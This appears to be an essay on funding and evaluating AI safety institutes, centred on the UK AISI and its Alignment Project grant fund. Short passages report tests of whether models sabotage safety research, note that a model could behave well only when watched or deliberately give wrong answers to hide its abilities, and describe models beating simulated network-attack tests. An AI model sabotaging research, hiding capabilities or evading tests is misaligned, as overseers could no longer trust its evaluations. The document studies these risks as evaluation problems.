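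The money also arrived at an unusually favorable time. It was part of a Budget that contained more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). Concern had grown after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). A government that increases funding when the public is alarmed may cut it when attention moves elsewhere, even if the risk has not changed.

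Organizations outside government, such as Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, are more likely to face something like graduation. Nonprofits and university teams with alignment grants will also need other funding when those grants end.

### What self-support would cost a safety institute

If a government told its safety institute to support itself, frontier developers would be the most likely funders. Charities, insurers and companies that use AI could also contribute, but the developers have far more money and the most immediate use for the institute's tests. Six of them could replace the British institute's £66 million a year by paying £11 million each, a small amount for companies of their size.

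Losing one of those six would cost the institute a sixth of its income. An engineering center can reduce that risk by recruiting more companies. After graduating, Georgia Tech's center for electronics packaging increased its industry memberships from about 15 to about 65. A safety institute cannot do the same, because very few companies build the most capable models.

Judging by the American survey, developers might pay for tests that help them release a model or reassure customers. They would have less reason to pay for theoretical alignment research, training for newcomers, or studies that might justify delaying a release. Public money is most valuable for this work, just as NSF money paid for research that companies praised but would not fund.

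An earlier study of the Engineering Research Centers, completed by SRI International in 2000, found that strong industrial support could make it harder for a center to keep its original character. A center that shifts toward its sponsors' immediate needs may still be useful, since helping industry was always part of its purpose, but a safety institute that did so would lose the independence that makes its findings valuable. It could still count as a success in a survey like the one in 2010 if it kept its name, had a healthy budget and did more work for companies than ever.

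An institute that survives by becoming a contractor for the companies it tests could be worse than one that closes, because governments and the public may go on trusting its approval of new models. If it closed, everyone would know that nobody was doing its work.

Company money need not have this effect if companies cannot withdraw it. A government could charge developers a compulsory fee and pass the money to the institute. The institute would still depend on the government, but taxpayers would not have to pay for it.

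### Four ways to plan for the end

A renewable fixed term suits work that will remain necessary but could be done badly. The term has to be long enough for people to plan. Stern and colleagues report that short funding periods weakened commitment in Hungarian centers. A Dutch program funded centers through a series of short periods, and participants planned for each period instead of for the longer time they were eventually given.

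Renewal also lets ministers put pressure on an institute that criticizes them. An early decision by outside reviewers would reduce that pressure. With a seven-year term and a decision in the fifth year, staff would have two years' notice of closure. Unlike the NSF, the reviewers should not demand a new vision, because an institute's most valuable contribution may be to run the same kinds of tests on each new model.

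An endowment offers the most independence but is expensive. If the British institute could spend a 3 percent return each year, as French universities could from their endowments, it would need £2.2 billion to cover its current budget. The extra £120 million would produce £3.6 million a year, enough to employ about 20 senior researchers but not to buy much computing.

A small endowment could therefore protect a core of researchers who work on unpopular questions, while annual budgets pay for testing. The endowment would need legal protection from the institute's host, as the Colorado case shows. The main disadvantage is that an endowed group can continue long after it has stopped being useful.

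Tapering a center's funding mainly protects people. When the NSF ended its support for two of the first six engineering centers early, it cut their money by a third in each of the next two years so that students would not lose their funding suddenly, according to the ERC Association. Two years is too short for a doctoral student who has just started, so a funder should also guarantee existing students enough money to finish.

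Some of a safety institute's costs do not shrink with its budget. It can hire fewer researchers, but it still needs full security to protect a developer's unreleased model. An institute that is losing its funding should therefore drop whole areas of work and fund the rest fully. Reducing a grant gradually also does not create a new sponsor for work that nobody else wants to fund.

A government should let an institute close if another public body can do the work better, if the institute's methods no longer reveal anything useful about current models, or if it has lost so much access or independence that its findings mislead people. Closure may also be right for a center created to solve one problem. One director of a closed engineering center questioned whether survival was desirable, since the early centers had already achieved the program's aims.

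Closing a safety institute is wrong if only the government's interest in the subject has changed. A minister who proposes it should have to explain who will take over the institute's testing. An orderly closure would also take time, because another public body would need to take over the institute's secret test questions, its records of past results and, if possible, the staff who understand them. If the questions leaked or went to a developer, any successor would have to start again.

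## Judging whether an institute advances alignment research

Before a government renews, redirects or closes an institute, it needs to know what the institute achieves. For alignment research, that means tracing whether funding leads to safer AI. Funding pays for staff and grants, which produce findings. Developers or governments use some of these findings, some of those uses change a model or a decision, and some of those changes reduce the risk of serious harm. Any step can fail, and the early steps are much easier to observe than the later ones.

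| Step | What an evaluator can observe | Counts that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and grants | Budgets, awards, what recruits did before | People trained or funded, some of whom would have worked on alignment anyway |
| Findings | Papers, code, whether other groups can repeat the results | Papers published and tests run |
| Use | Developers' technical reports, drafts of government policy | Briefings given and findings shared |
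| Changed models or decisions | Tests before and after a fix, releases delayed or restricted | Fixes made, if trivial and serious ones count equally |
| Reduced risk | Incidents and near misses | Years without a disaster |

All the counts in the right-hand column can rise without any improvement in alignment. Papers are the most familiar example. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. If the hardest parts of alignment are still too confusing to write papers about, a funder that rewards papers will draw researchers away from those parts.

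The number of tests an institute runs is no better a measure of its contribution to alignment research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the British institute checked whether Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research when acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The results were "initial evidence against" such a tendency in an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, but the institute warns that a model with the tendency might act on it only when confident of not being caught.

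Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model would sabotage research when it mattered, and a test catches half of such models. A clean result reduces the chance to about 5 percent. If the other half behave well in every test of this kind, a hundred more such tests will leave the chance at about 5 percent. The institute found that models, when asked, could barely distinguish its tests from real use. That is reassuring, although a model could hide this ability by deliberately giving wrong answers.

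Influence on governments is even harder to measure because much of it is private. *Reflections on AISI* says that technical research often informs important policy choices, mostly out of public view. In one visible example, Irving helped check the wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. An evaluator with permission to see government files could compare drafts from before and after the institute's advice. Officials could also record their plans before reading a report from the institute, which would show whether the report changed their minds.

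### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, the British institute's international grant fund, is the best available case for testing these ideas. It began in July 2025 with £15 million, a week after the White House called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives it the two broad goals of preventing AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and designing systems that do not try.

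The funders include the British, Canadian and Australian governments, several charities and investors, and four companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. By February 2026 they had raised the total to more than £27 million, which Resolution's founders probably rounded to £30 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth. It says it wants "uncorrelated" work by outsiders because nobody knows which approaches to alignment will last. Because developers help pay for the fund, an evaluator should check whether proposals likely to embarrass those developers received less funding than others with similar scores.

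AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute judged each on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals and chose 60, about 7 percent of all applications. The winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

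One of the winners is LawZero, whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the fund's advisory board. That does not mean he influenced the award, but anyone evaluating the fund should find judges with no stake in it.

The evaluator would also need to avoid counting projects twice. Amii (2026) reports that the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program is paying for two projects by Amii researchers as part of the Alignment Project. Britain and Canada could each list these same two projects among their achievements.

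The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but it did not open. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says the institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to run other academic grant programs. It gives no reason, but the departure of Resolution's founders may have contributed.

### An early result

Most of the projects have not finished. They last one year by default, but some last two, such as a grant that pays for five researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany, so most results should arrive in 2027 and 2028. One substantial study is already out, and it shows how hard it is to judge even good work.

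*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) examined a method that developers have been investigating. Before the last stages of training, developers train a model on many documents about how it should behave. They hope the model will learn the principles and apply them in situations that its later training does not cover.

The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. The clerk can follow a charter of fairness rules or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about clerks who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In test cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

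They then changed 164 of the training examples, or 2 percent, to favor the cheapest crew and repeated the training. The model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Testing the model only by asking about its values would therefore not have revealed the change.

The documents also did little to teach rules that later training left out. A model that had read about the charter followed two such rules 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had read unrelated documents. For a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent.

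The study is limited by its simplified settings and by having only one training run for most conditions. Baines and colleagues also expect that frontier developers have better versions of the method that outsiders cannot see. But it is still useful to know that a method may fail when a little of the later training data conflicts with it, as could easily happen in practice.

Whether the study has reduced any risk depends on what developers do with it. OpenAI's researchers had reported in March that the effects of such training tended to disappear during later training, while Anthropic's researchers found in May that some persisted. The study adds independent evidence on a question that both developers were already investigating. If one of them changes its training, the study might deserve much of the credit or none of it. The Alignment Project also shared the cost with a charity, Coefficient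 Giving, so neither funder can claim full credit for the result.

### What a runner-up comparison could detect

The rejected finalists form a natural comparison group. If all 101 shortlisted teams submitted full proposals and all 60 winners came from the shortlist, 41 teams were rejected. Suppose an evaluator chooses an outcome in advance, such as producing a finding that an independent group later confirms, and 30 percent of the rejected teams achieve it. The evaluator then needs to know how much better the winners must do before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

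The usual standard has two parts. A difference counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time, which gives the number 1.96. The study should also have 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the specified size, which gives 0.84. The smallest difference that meets both conditions is approximately:

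(1.96 + 0.84) × √[0.3 × 0.7 × (1/60 + 1/41)] = 2.8 × 0.093 = 0.26

The winners' success rate would therefore have to be 56 percent, 26 percentage points higher than the rejected teams' rate. About 34 of the winners' 60 projects would have to succeed, compared with 18 at the rejected teams' rate. This formula assumes that results vary equally in both groups. More complete versions of the formula give 27 or 28 points.

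Few grant programs have an effect that large. If the true difference were 10 points, which would still be a good result, the comparison would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting it. For an 80 percent chance, the evaluator would need about 350 teams in each group. A finding of "no significant effect" from this round would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the fund worked.

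A fairer comparison would also be less precise. The teams just above and just below the cutoff are the most similar, but using only the closest 20 on each side would raise the smallest detectable difference to 41 points. Combining five rounds of the same size would reduce the smallest detectable difference to about 12 points, but there has been only one round so far. The institute could add finalists from its other grant programs if it records the same outcomes for all of them.

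More detailed outcomes would also help. Suppose experts score each team's work from 0 to 10, and the scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points. The comparison could then detect a difference of 1.1 points. If the teams' earlier records and the panel's scores explained half of the variation, adjusting for them would lower the detectable difference to 0.8 points.

The selection process also complicates a comparison of funded and refused teams. According to AISI's *How to apply*, a staff member spent four weeks helping each finalist improve its proposal. Refused finalists got this help too, so the comparison would miss any benefit from it. Each funder could also score proposals by its own criteria, so there may be no single cutoff, and an evaluator would need every funder's scores.

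An average can miss what matters most, because alignment may depend on a few breakthroughs. Irving does not think any single approach is very likely to work. Even if grants tripled each team's chance of a breakthrough from 1 to 3 percent, which would be an enormous success, there would still be a 16 percent chance that none of the 60 projects produced one. The comparison is worth making because it is cheap, but a fund like this also needs other evidence.

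### Judging and tracing the work itself

Blind rating is the most practical addition. Experts would read work by funded and refused teams, and similar work by people who never applied, without knowing who wrote or funded it. They would judge whether the main claim is correct, whether it is likely to hold for more capable models, and whether they would use the work. Some raters should work outside AI companies, and some should be skeptical of the fund's whole approach.

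Alignment is a small field, so raters will recognize some of the authors. The evaluator can ask raters to guess who wrote each piece, then check whether those who guessed correctly gave different scores. Raters will also disagree about what matters. Those who think today's methods will work on future models will value improvements to those methods, while those who expect the methods to fail will prefer theory. The evaluator should publish the two groups' scores separately, because a single average would hide the disagreement.

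Expert ratings do not show whether anyone used the work. To find out, an evaluator could choose about ten findings in advance, including some that look unimportant, and trace what happened to each. For each developer, the evaluator would check whether staff knew about the finding, whether they tested it, what they changed, and whether they had already planned that change. Choosing the findings in advance prevents the institute from presenting only its successes.

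OpenAI and Anthropic introduced monitoring systems after the institute began its research on AI control. The institute's work may have persuaded the companies or helped them build something they already wanted, or they may have reached the same idea independently. The order of public events cannot distinguish these explanations, but dated internal documents could.

Outsiders cannot usually see such documents. But OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for the Alignment Project, so the institute could ask that any company joining a future round report each year which funded findings it had tested and what it had learned. A trusted reviewer could check the answers in confidence. Even knowing that a company had tried an idea and rejected it would help.

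An evaluator may find few successes in some kinds of research. Resolution says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers build their most advanced models. Resolution argues for a new and larger organization, which is a reason to stress the failures of small ones. But if the claim is right, an evaluator who finds that developers have adopted nothing after two years should not single out one fund for blame.

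The evaluator also needs records of work that failed. Each Alignment Project grantee must submit a final report, which the project team uses to judge whether the work achieved its agreed outcomes. This encourages applicants to promise outcomes they are sure to achieve. The AI Security Institute's smaller Challenge Fund asks for proposals that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", but an applicant's promise is poor evidence that the work needed the grant.

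Final reports would be better if teams described what they tried, what did not work, and what they would advise others not to repeat. The institute could publish these accounts and pay researchers for the time it takes to write them. If a fund for risky research reports almost no failures, it is probably either choosing safe projects or receiving inaccurate reports from researchers.

### Findings that also make models more capable

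Some alignment research makes AI systems more powerful or more useful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It made models better at following instructions and helped turn them into popular products. Similarly, one of the three projects in the AISI announcement aims to make the results of AI training more predictable, but it will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance.

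Adoption is an especially misleading measure for alignment research. A company has a commercial reason to adopt a finding that improves its product, and little reason to adopt one that only adds costs. An evaluator who counts adoptions will therefore favor the research most likely to speed up AI development. Companies are also most likely to fund this research themselves, so public money may add least there.

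Not all such work is harmful. If a safer training method also works better, developers may use it without being forced to. But an evaluator should ask the raters to score each finding separately for its effects on safety and on capabilities, and to judge whether companies would soon have found it anyway. The two scores will be rough guesses. Combining them depends on how dangerous faster progress is, and the raters are likely to disagree about that.

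The problem also affects what researchers publish. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, but only after checking whether a finding could be misused. To give researchers credit for findings they withhold, an institute could ask a few outside experts with the necessary clearance to rate that work as they would published work.

### Harms that did not happen

A safety institute may succeed by preventing a disaster, which leaves nothing to observe. Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of an AI disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of five years without a disaster would then rise from 90 percent to 95 percent. Five years without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence that the safeguard works, even though halving the risk would justify a great deal of spending.

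Evaluators have to look for intermediate signs of progress. For example, when the institute reports a weakness and a developer fixes it, a different team can attack the model before and after the fix. If 40 of 100 attacks succeed before the fix and four succeed after it, the fix has clearly made those attacks harder. It may not have reduced the total risk by the same amount, because real attackers may switch to another method or another company's model.

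Before a model's release, the institute could also record which of its unresolved findings it expects to cause incidents and how likely each is to do so. Reviewers could later check whether incidents followed more often from findings that developers ignored than from those they addressed. This comparison would be imperfect because developers may fix the most dangerous problems first, but it would show whether the institute can tell serious problems from minor ones.

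This approach works better for security than for alignment. As Irving points out, developers agree on the details of some risks, such as misuse of biology, and have built defenses that an institute can try to break. They disagree about how an AI system might escape human control, and even about whether it could. If the government judges an institute mainly on what evaluators can measure, the institute's managers will have a reason to move staff from alignment to security. The government should therefore assess the two kinds of work separately and accept weaker evidence of progress on alignment.

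### Reviews that take longer than the research

A major review every five years suits an institution whose subject changes slowly, but in AI the evidence can go out of date while the reviewers are still writing. The British institute's tests of hacking ability are a recent example.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of these in every completed run. This network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

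*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that it was beaten in its first round of testing. The models had their safeguards switched off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start, so the result does not show that the public versions could break into a well-defended company. But a panel that began work in April and reported in December would have had to rewrite its conclusions about what models can do.

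Staff can change just as quickly. A five-year review of the Alignment Project might begin long after the people who chose its projects had left.

More frequent reviews have drawbacks too. They take up researchers' time, and they favor projects that produce something every few months. If reviews took place every six months, a theorist who needs three years to solve a problem would look like a failure at the first five.

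The solution is to separate two questions that a five-year review usually combines. The first is whether the institute is working on the right problems. A small standing panel could consider this twice a year and whenever something important changes, such as a model passing a test that the institute expected to remain difficult. For long-term projects, the panel would ask only whether the research question still matters, without demanding results.

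The second question is what the institute's work achieved. Answering it takes years and requires a fixed set of measures that remain meaningful as models improve. For example, once every new model passes a test, evaluators can no longer rank models by success rate, but they can still measure how the time and cost of passing are falling. The comparison of finalists, the blind ratings and the traced findings all belong in this slower evaluation.

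The institute has to start the slower evaluation early. The first one-year grants from the Alignment Project are due to end in early 2027. By then, the institute should have every funder's scores, permission to track the finalists who were refused funding, and a list of outcomes to measure, chosen before it knows which projects succeeded.
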